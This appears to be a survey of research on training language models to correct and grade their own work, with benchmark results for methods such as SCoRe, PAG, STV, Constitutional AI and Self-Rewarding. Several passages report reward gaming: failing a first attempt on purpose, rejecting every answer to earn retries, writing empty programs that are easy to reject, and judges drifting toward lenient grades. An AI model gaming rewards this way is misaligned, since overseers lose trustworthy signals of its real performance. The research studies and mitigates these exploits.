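The bonus makes correcting a wrong answer earn much more than spoiling a right one, whereas without it correcting earns no more. But a wrong answer followed by a right one now also earns more than two right answers, so a model might learn to fail its first attempt on purpose. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) warns about this kind of exploit. It doesn't seem to have happened in SCoRe, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

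In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. This left 4 × 6 = 24, and the model gave the correct answer, 3.

### What the 15.6 points consist of

After SCoRe training, the model's accuracy on MATH rose 4.4 points between its first and second attempts, from 60.0% to 64.4%. The original model's accuracy fell 11.2 points when it revised its answers. Kumar and colleagues report the difference between these changes as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction.

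Most of that improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points. The share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, but this slightly understates the progress because the trained model had fewer wrong answers left to correct. It corrected 14.5% of its initially wrong answers, up from 9.7% before training, and spoiled 2.3% of its initially correct ones, down from 30%.

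A user of the original model could avoid the 11.2-point loss by not asking for a revision. SCoRe's second answers were 11.8 points more accurate than that model's first answers. Better first answers accounted for 7.4 points of this gain, and correction for the other 4.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts improved first answers even more, to 61.8%. SCoRe's second answers beat that simpler training by 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but required a second model call.

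Correction contributed more on programming problems. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, using unit tests for the reward, and tested it on HumanEval. After training, its score rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% before training. Since first attempts didn't improve, the gain came from revision, although they don't report how single-attempt training would have done on code. The same experiment shows the effect of distribution shift. Pair-SFT was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs from PaLM 2 (59.8% against 60.6%), but its score fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

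They also compared their method with majority voting, which many earlier studies had not done. On MATH, voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Revision takes somewhat more computation because the model has to read the first solution, but the result is good evidence that trained correction adds to the gain from voting.

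### A replication, and a check before each revision

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SCoRe for open models because the original code wasn't public. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on one attempt and on two attempts, and with their own method. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 before and after revision, averaged over 32 runs.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
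|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 → 26.6 | 53.2 → 52.4 |
| One attempt | 32.4 → 32.4 | 61.6 → 62.4 |
| Two attempts | 33.3 → 35.4 | 62.1 → 64.0 |
| SCoRe | 32.0 → 35.2 | 61.9 → 63.9 |
| PAG | 35.1 → 36.7 | 62.2 → 65.2 |

With SCoRe, revision again raised accuracy instead of lowering it, but the gain was smaller, and final accuracy was only 1.5 to 2.8 points higher than with single-attempt training. SCoRe did no better than plain two-attempt training, so its extra stage and bonus may matter less than Kumar and colleagues thought. On the larger Qwen2.5 7B, SCoRe scored half a point higher than plain two-attempt training, averaged over four benchmarks.

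With SCoRe, the model rewrites every answer, while with PAG it first checks its answer and rewrites it only if it judges the answer wrong. During PAG training, both the answers and these verdicts are graded against the answer key. Jiang and colleagues had to keep the two rewards separate. When they also counted the reward for a successful revision towards the verdict, the model learned to reject every answer, because a rejection always gave it another attempt.

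The trained 1.5B model recognised 91.2% of its right answers and 65.8% of its wrong ones. On the same checking task, the SCoRe version recognised 14.3% and 0.4%. A model that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on one of these measures, so most of the SCoRe version's replies can't have contained a clear verdict. SCoRe training had taught the model to write a better second answer, but not to tell whether its first was right.

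Very small models may need a different approach. Cho and colleagues found that SCoRe's first stage failed when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on code. When the model's second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because the two programs were so similar, the penalty for changing the first also held back the second, and the training broke down. Jiang and colleagues did not have this problem with a Qwen model of the same size, but theirs had already learned to follow instructions and was solving mathematics problems.

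Cho and colleagues removed the penalty and gave partial credit for each unit test passed. With this reward, accuracy on MBPP rose from 45.0% to 54.2% between attempts, as the model repaired 11.0% of the programs and broke 1.8%. On HumanEval, which wasn't part of the training, accuracy rose 3.0 points. Some repairs were very simple. In one of the three examples they print, the logic was already correct and the model only had to rename the function to match the tests.

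When Qi and colleagues trained models on their own verdicts, the results also depended on model size. Preference pairs made from successful revisions worked better than pairs made from single verdicts for the 4B and 12B models, but the 1B model didn't benefit as consistently.

### Checks written by a stronger model

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to solve a problem, check the solution, and try again if the check fails, all in one response. It first fine-tunes them on three to five thousand examples with up to four attempts each, giving harder problems more attempts. The examples include the models' own wrong attempts, but the models are trained to write only the checks and the final correct solution. *S²R* then applies reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems, with rewards based on the answer key.

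| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 49.6 | 55.0 |

These are scores on MATH-500. The 30.6-point gain in the first row is the paper's best-known result, but it is weak evidence about self-correction. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a raw model, not trained to follow instructions, and the developers' instruction-trained version scored 83.2% without S²R. Fine-tuning the raw model on the same number of long solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, raised its score to 80.2%. Most of the gain probably came from the model learning to use mathematical skills it already had, which many kinds of training can achieve. The other two models gained 13.6 and 7.0 points in total.

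The checks in the training examples also came from outside the models being trained. GPT-4 wrote them, GPT-4o polished them, and the researchers used the answer key to discard any with the wrong verdict. The S²R models therefore learned to check their work by imitating GPT-4, although Ma and colleagues present the method as an alternative to imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

In one study, GPT-4 was asked to check each answer without solving the problem again, for example by working backwards from the answer. Models trained on these checks caught more mistakes than models trained to re-solve the problem. Trained on these checks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught 68.0% of wrong answers, compared with 56.7% when trained to re-solve, but it also accepted fewer right answers (82.8% compared with 91.2%). A model that re-solves a problem is likely to repeat its original error, which may be why it approves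 more wrong answers.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also has a version that uses a teacher's explanations of errors. It first trains the model to choose better individual reasoning steps, then teaches it to check and correct them, on the theory that a model must reason well to repair its reasoning.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

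An answer key can teach a model to judge whether a solution is correct, but not to explain what went wrong. DeepSeekMath-V2 used human-labelled proofs and a second checking model to improve its criticism. Wu and Raghunathan used a cheaper source of feedback, the model itself, which often located errors better when given a reference solution. In their method, self-trained verification (STV), a copy of the model that is given the reference solution teaches a copy that isn't.

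The loop works as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution y₀ to the problem x.
2. In each round, the verifier reads the latest solution and returns a verdict v and written feedback f.
3. If the verdict is "accept", the loop ends. Otherwise the generator writes a new solution based on x, its last solution and f.
4. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, 20 in the main experiments.

Training changes only the verifier. The student, V_θ, sees the problem and a solution y. The teacher, V*, is the same model with the reference solution y* added to its prompt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

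L(θ) = E[ D( V_θ(·|x, y) ‖ V*(·|x, y, y*) ) ] + λ L_RL(θ),

where D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and E is an average over the generator's solutions to the training problems. The second term is reinforcement learning that rewards the verifier for a correct verdict, and λ sets its weight. STV therefore needs reference solutions and an answer key during training, but neither when the finished verifier is in use.

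The student has to learn from text it writes itself. When Wu and Raghunathan fine-tuned it on feedback the teacher had written, the loop's accuracy didn't improve. Their explanation, which is similar to distribution shift in SCoRe, is that once the student writes something the teacher wouldn't have, its training examples no longer show it how to continue.

The tests used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, on problems it usually failed. The "hardest" groups contain problems it never solved in trial attempts, and the "hard" groups contain those it solved less than 20% of the time. The science questions cover chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

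| System | Mathematics, hardest | Mathematics, hard | Science, hardest | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, STV verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, one attempt | – | – | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The largest gain was in science, from 1.5% to 21.0%. This increase is fourteenfold partly because the researchers had picked questions the model couldn't answer. The mathematics gains were smaller. On the hard group, results were 6.8 points higher with the trained verifier than with the untrained one.

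Wu and Raghunathan point out that the 8B model with STV beat much larger models, but it had up to 21 attempts and 20 rounds of feedback, while the larger models had one attempt. A fairer comparison is with other ways of using the same training problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the generator raised its single-attempt accuracy to about 11% on the hardest mathematics group and 37% on the hard one. Both figures are higher than the original generator achieved with the STV verifier, and the trained generator needs only one model call. Training the verifier usually takes less compute, because its output is short, and it also improved the loop's results when the generator had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

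Other ways of training the verifier did worse. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped slightly. Adding a reward for feedback that GPT-5.2 judged to be good had little effect. GPT-5.2 was used here in place of DeepSeek's second checking model. A trained 4B verifier did almost as well as the 8B one, reaching 26.4% on the hard mathematics group.

Training improved the verifier's feedback as well as its verdicts. When correct verdicts were supplied in both cases, the loop solved 3.2 percentage points more of the hard problems with feedback from the trained verifier than with feedback from the untrained one.

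In one example, a sequence begins with the numbers from 1 to 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The limit is 1347, because the later starting numbers stay in the running average longer and so count more. The generator answered 1010 because it assumed that the sequence would settle at the average of the starting numbers. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, while the trained one rejected it and explained that repeated averaging leads to a different limit.

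The trained verifier's feedback still wasn't always sound. In a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the answer, but it marked an elapsed time of 140 hours as wrong and then calculated the correct time as 140 hours.

Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with choosing among independent solutions. They generated as many independent solutions as the revision loop produced, and the same verifier picked one that it accepted. Revision did better with the original generator but worse with the generator trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which had practised only first attempts and never learned to use feedback.

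### Training the generator inside the loop

The next step, verifier-in-the-loop training, taught that generator to use the feedback. The generator goes through several rounds with the STV verifier, which doesn't change during this training. The generator's reward depends on whether its final answer matches the answer key.

Wu and Raghunathan started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After training in the loop, it did better with the verifier's help, as expected. More surprisingly, its accuracy on first attempts, before any feedback, also rose, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps gave no gain.

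The reward doesn't obviously require a better first attempt, since the generator could rely on feedback to fix a bad one. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from feedback teaches more general reasoning skills, but they don't isolate the cause.

Part of the explanation may be that feedback makes success more common. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including a success, and without one, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. If feedback raises the success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 57%. The same weights produce first and later attempts, so learning from a successful revision can also change the model's first answers.

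*MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that writes code to reproduce charts. In one phase of training, the model practised improving each first attempt in several ways, and it also got better at first attempts.

The effect doesn't depend on the specially trained verifier. In another version, the generator got feedback from its own untrained checking, and the procedure used no reference solutions. The researchers also tried giving the generator the first half of a reference solution during training and having it write the rest. The table averages results across the two groups of mathematics problems.

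| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, with its own untrained feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Continuing half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| In the loop, with the STV verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The model's own feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, and 9.0 of the 12.9 gained after 20 rounds. This is some of the best evidence that self-feedback can help in training even when it is too weak to help much at test time.

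Wu and Raghunathan describe this version as using no oracle solutions, but that is true only of worked solutions. Training still used an answer key to determine which attempts earned a reward. This limited the harm from bad feedback, because a revision that followed bad advice to a wrong answer earned nothing. *CoVerRL* (2026), which trains checking and correction without any labels, notes that few earlier studies had attempted this.

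### Training one model to solve and compare

V1-PairRL, from the same paper as V1-Infer, trains a model to choose between its answers instead of rewriting them. Singh and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write four programs for each problem and make four comparisons between pairs of them. The training objective adds the two skills together:

J = J_gen + λ J_pair,

with λ = 1. Unit tests supply the outside information for both parts, since they show which programs are correct. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. In a comparison, the model gives each program a score v between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on how close v is to the truth y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Each program contributes

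½ (1 − |v − y|) if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model scores a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.3. It earns 0.45 for the first and nothing for the second, because 0.3 is too far from 0.

The cut-off at 0.2 prevents a model from always getting half the maximum reward by giving every program 0.5 without judging it. Pairs in which both programs were wrong also caused a problem. The model could easily get a reward for rejecting them, and it began to write empty programs that were easy to reject. The researchers therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

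For comparison, the researchers trained one model only to write programs and another to write programs and score them one at a time. Each model had eight responses per problem in training. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the model trained to judge programs in pairs chose a correct program 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the model that scored them separately. Its lead was 6.8 points on a newer version and 7.3 points on CodeContests. These gains reflect both better training and a better way of choosing, because each model chose its answer using the format it was trained on.

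The pairwise model also wrote better programs than the model trained only to write them. On single attempts, it scored 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on the two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests, even though it had written half as many programs during training.

Some of that advantage may come from finishing more responses within the token limit rather than from better judgment. Training made all the models reason at greater length, and they often reached the limit before finishing, the writing-only model most often. Singh and colleagues gave unfinished responses another 2,000 tokens and prompted the model to answer immediately. A model that needed this less often would score higher even if it were no better at programming.

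As with SCoRe, the model did better when it practised on its current work. It scored lower on all three benchmarks when Singh and colleagues trained it to compare programs that the original model had written before training began.

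## Can a model be trained on grades it gives itself?

SCoRe, STV and V1-PairRL all need an answer key or unit tests during training. Many requests to an assistant, such as those for advice or a short story, have neither. For these, developers usually rely on a reward model trained on human comparisons. Since 2022, several groups have replaced some or nearly all of those comparisons with ones made by a model.

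### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without collecting any human labels of harm. Their method has two stages, and they wrote a separate set of 16 principles for each. Together, the principles form what they call a constitution. The first stage produces examples to imitate:

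1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. It criticises its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then criticizes its own answer because the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites the answer to advise against it.

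In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. A reward model trained on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness then supplies the score for reinforcement learning.

This is self-improvement only in a loose sense. The judge was usually a pretrained model separate from the assistant, and people supplied the principles, the helpfulness labels and about 42,000 of the harmful prompts.

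Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the final model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the first stage alone, the model was more harmful than the one trained on human labels.

The comparison unfairly favours the new method. When two responses were equally harmless, the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive one. The baseline had learned from older labels, which Bai and colleagues think rewarded evasive answers. Part of its disadvantage may therefore come from the change in instructions rather than the quality of the AI's judgments.

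The researchers also tested whether the written criticisms were necessary by having models rewrite their answers without criticizing them first. For small models, a reward model trained on human judgments of harm gave higher scores to rewrites that followed a criticism, but for large models there was almost no difference. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were generally less harmful than the original answers. The instruction to remove harmful content may account for most of that improvement. The researchers kept the criticisms partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

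Each rewrite raised the harmlessness score but lowered the helpfulness score. Models given too much reinforcement learning became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stays fixed while the assistant learns. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both assistant and judge, so that training could improve its judging too. They started with Llama 2 70B, before any fine-tuning, and two small sets of human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations:

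- 3,200 instructions with highly rated human answers taught the model to respond.
- 1,630 examples taught it to grade. Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no written assessments, so a version of the model wrote the assessments, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with the human rankings.

Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first version, M1. Each later version came from a round of self-grading:

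1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new instructions.
2. The current version writes four candidate responses to each instruction.
3. It grades each candidate three times, and the procedure averages the grades. The rubric awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The candidates with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair. The procedure discards the instruction if all the scores are equal.
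5. The researchers train the model on these pairs with DPO.

M1's grades produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2's grades produced 6,942 pairs for training M3. A model's bias toward its own writing shouldn't distort the pairs, because the model wrote all the candidates.

Training on pairs was essential. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on 11,254 responses that the model had given full marks, the resulting model did no better than the baseline, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%. The judging examples also mattered, because without them most grades were 4 out of 5, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round.

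On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the three versions, M1, M2 and M3, won 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% of comparisons, respectively. In direct comparisons, M2 won 55.5% and lost 11.7% against M1, and M3 won 47.7% and lost 12.5% against M2.

The model's judging improved less. M1 agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 78.7% of the time, M2 80.4% and M3 81.7%. A version trained without the judging examples scored 65.1%, so most of the improvement came from those examples, which had been filtered using human rankings. Self-training added the other 3 points, but the test used only about 190 instructions.

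Self-grading did little for mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. On MT-Bench, the average score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, only slightly above the 3.93 scored by a model fine-tuned on the human answers alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training instructions contained too few reasoning problems. The rubric is also poorly suited to mathematics because it has no separate point for correctness, so a wrong solution can still earn points for being relevant, clear and well organised.

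### Better answers or longer ones?

GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, and on AlpacaEval it tends to favour longer answers. M3's responses to the AlpacaEval instructions were on average 2.3 times as long as M1's, so the doubling of the win rate could partly reflect length, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledged. They also judged responses to 50 instructions themselves in blind comparisons, and their preferences followed the same trend as GPT-4's, though people may like longer answers too.

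The researchers trained only three versions of one starting model, so there were two rounds of self-grading. They also used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training in each round, which gave a stronger model some influence over the result.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) later repeated the procedure for three rounds with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They used the length-controlled score in their paper, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

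| Version | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-grading | 16.1 | 23.5 | 1,549 |
| After round 1 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 1,916 |
| After round 2 | 27.2 | 24.8 | 2,446 |
| After round 3 | 28.4 | 24.0 | 2,871 |

After three rounds, the ordinary win rate had risen by 12.3 points, but the length-controlled win rate had risen by only half a point. With a weaker version of Mistral, the length-controlled score began and ended at 10.7%. The 70B model's answers may have improved more, because a larger model may be a better judge, but these results make its uncontrolled win rates weak evidence of better answers.

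### Judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses the length problem and trains the judge directly. In the experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote seven responses to each instruction and graded each response 11 times.

To control length, the procedure treats responses with nearly equal scores as equally good. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for an instruction, the top tier runs from

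(1 − ρ)S_max + ρS_min

up to S_max, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the width of the tier. The shortest response in the top tier becomes the better half of the pair. The longest response in a matching bottom tier becomes the worse half. With scores from 3 to 5 and ρ = 0.4, for example, any response scoring at least 4.2 could be the better one, and any scoring at most 3.8 could be the worse one.

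The model's third role is meta-judge. For each instruction, the procedure selects the response whose 11 grades vary most. The meta-judge compares the written judgments behind those grades in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and decides which judgment applies the rubric more accurately. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair that trains the model to judge.

The table compares this with self-rewarding training that used the same length control but no meta-judge. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

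| Round | Without meta-judge | With meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-grading | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

The main result is a rise from 22.9% to 39.4%. About 2.5 points came from fine-tuning on judging examples based on human rankings, 10 from self-grading with length control, and 4 from the meta-judge. The researchers themselves measured the starting model at 24.6%, which would reduce the gain from fine-tuning to about one point.

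The 10-point gain is good evidence that self-grading can improve responses in ways other than making them longer, since average length barely changed. The meta-judge's contribution is less certain. It added only 0.6 points after the third round, and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% with it and 27.3% without, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

The model also did not clearly become a better judge of its own responses. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the model's choice of its best and worst responses 64.5% of the time with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it. The meta-judge helped more on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled first, where agreement was 57.4% with it and 53.0% without, but there were only 170 of those pairs.

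The meta-judge quickly became biased toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher-scoring one 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. This taught the judge to be generous, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Grades so close to the maximum leave little room to tell good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and in the last two they trained the model only on its responses.

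*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) identifies a related danger in reinforcement learning. If a separate verifier provides the reward, the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier scores higher. If the generator and verifier share weights, the reward also rises when the verifier becomes more lenient, and ordinary training does not favor better answers over easier grading. In the paper's experiment, a model trained this way without safeguards lost about 19 points on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, in 400 steps.

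### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO contains a second judge. Besides grading a response in writing, it assigns the response an implicit score,

β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which measures how much more probable training has made response y than it was under the reference copy. If the model's preferences were coherent, its written grades and its implicit scores should usually favour the same response. Zhou and colleagues found that in self-rewarding training they disagreed on about half of the pairs, which is what one would expect if the two were unrelated. The disagreement didn't shrink over three rounds.

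One method has the model compare two responses under several prompts, and trains its written and implicit judgments to agree with high confidence. It applies DPO only to pairs on which the two judgments already agree, and adjusts for length in later rounds. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% when a separate reward model chose the pairs. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rose from 22.1% to 35.0%.

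On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, the two judges were more accurate when they agreed than either was alone. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because two judges in one model can share an error. The written judge from ordinary self-rewarding training was right only about 50% of the time with the weaker Mistral model, which is no better than chance, and about 60% with the stronger one. This helps explain why self-grading alone had improved these models so little.

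How much the agreement contributed is less clear, since the method changes several things at once. In a test that repeated only the last round, removing the consistency training lowered Mistral-7B's score from 24.9% to 22.7%, and removing the DPO training on agreed pairs lowered it to 22.4%. Both scores were still well above the 18.5% at the start of that round. As in the earlier work, mathematics didn't improve. GSM8K accuracy stayed near 36% for one model and 49% for the other.

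### Grading one step at a time

A single grade for a long mathematical solution is hard to assign and gives the model little information about which step was wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well GPT-4o's judgments matched human ones. Agreement was 0.32 when GPT-4o scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidate steps.

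In one method, a model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest form a preference pair. The solution continues from the winner, and the process repeats until the solution is complete. If all the candidates tie, the procedure goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on these preference pairs, without using the correct final answers.

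The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. The "start" columns show accuracy after fine-tuning on example solutions and judgments, and the "end" columns after three rounds of self-grading.

| Model | Whole-solution grades, start | Whole-solution grades, end | Step grades, start | Step grades, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.9 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 55.7 |
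| 72B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 60.6 |

Step-by-step grading did better with both models, but much of its advantage comes from two contests with few problems. The 72B model gained 10 points on AIME and 12.5 on AMC, a total of eight problems. On the four larger benchmarks, it gained an average of 1.3 points. The 7B model's gains on those four were more convincing, averaging 2.6 points, including a rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH.

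The model learned to judge mostly from outside sources. OpenAI's o1 generated the judgments used to train it to compare steps, and the researchers kept only those that matched a reward model trained on PRM800K, a set of human labels for individual steps. This fine-tuning raised the 7B model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57.2% to 92.8%. After three rounds of self-grading, its accuracy was 92.2%. The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own grades once a stronger model has taught it to grade, but it does not show that the model can improve its grading on its own.

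### SPIN: telling the target answers from its own

Self-Play Fine-Tuning, or SPIN, doesn't use grades. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model already fine-tuned on a set of good answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt in that set, then learns to prefer the original answer. If y is the original answer, y′ is the model's own, and π_t is the version that wrote it, training minimises the average of

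−log σ( λ [ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)) ] ).

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the winner, the model's own answer as the loser, the previous version of the model as the reference, and λ in place of β. The new version then writes the answers for the next round.

One prompt was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and named buses as historically the most popular choice. The model's first answer gave precise and possibly invented percentages, such as 55% for cars. After one round of training, the model described the options without percentages.

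Training stops by itself when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Any given answer is then equally likely to be the winner or the loser, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out on average.

How fast the model approaches that point depends on λ. In the ideal case, the next version's probability for an answer y is proportional to

π_t(y) · [ p(y)/π_t(y) ]^(1/λ),

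where p is the probability of that answer in the dataset. Suppose there are only two possible answers to a question, and the dataset gives the first one 80% of the time while the model gives it 20% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 50%, 67% and 74% over three rounds, in ever smaller steps towards 80%. With λ = 1, it would reach 80% at once.

The measured gains shrank similarly. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with 2.66 points added in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Continuing ordinary fine-tuning on the full set of original answers added less than 1 point, so the model gained more from the data when training contrasted those answers with its own.

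SPIN can't improve a model beyond the quality of its target data, and it treats the dataset's answer as better even when that answer is wrong and the model's is right. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the targets came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models had produced, although the paper describes them as human answers. The model was therefore learning to imitate a stronger model.

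### Use in released models

Constitutional AI is the clearest case of these methods being used in a product. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names it as part of the training of Claude, the company's public assistant. This shows that the method is practical for a commercial system, but not how much of Claude's behaviour comes from it.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Chinese reasoning model trained to check its own attempts. According to the report, even advanced models that solve problems well often can't tell whether their solutions are right without a known answer to compare them with. When the model stopped improving during reinforcement learning, the developers switched to a phase in which it judged its own recent attempts. They report that this sped up training and improved its answers. The self-checking was an extra exercise and didn't replace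 outside information about which answers were correct.

Other training methods also tie the model's judgments to something outside it. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model first learns to assess its own text by imitating a teacher. It is then rewarded when its verdicts match labels from a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a separate language model learns to judge responses and then supplies the reward. Results were better when this judge had practised on responses from the model it would grade, much as SCoRe worked better when a model practised on its current mistakes.

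For agents, self-judgment can add detail to a reward otherwise based only on success or failure. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes this for coding. After an agent attempts a task several times, the same model compares the attempts with the same test result and gives the better ones a limited bonus. The model can see a correct patch only while judging.

*StraTA* (2026) bases most of an agent's reward on whether it completes the task, and a small part on the agent's own judgments of its individual steps. Measured against GPT-5.5's verdicts, the accuracy of these judgments rose from 72.6% to 90.1% in the first 50 training steps. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, but the small weight on these judgments limits the damage from either model's mistakes.

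## Can a model's agreement with itself, or its confidence, replace a grade?

Having a model grade its own answers takes extra computation, and training can make the grades more lenient. For questions with a short final answer, developers can skip the grading and reward the model when its answers to the same question agree. They can also reward it for being confident, which works even when there are no short answers to compare.

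### Training on the majority answer

A majority vote can supply training labels as well as select an answer. The model answers a question many times, the procedure treats the most common final answer as correct, and training makes the responses that reached it more likely. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own solutions that agreed with the majority.

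*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea in reinforcement learning, so the votes change as the model does. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the benchmark's own questions without seeing their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer wins the vote. Training then uses 32 of the responses, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the winning answer and 0 if it doesn't. On AIME 2024, the model goes through the 30 problems 80 times.

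| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

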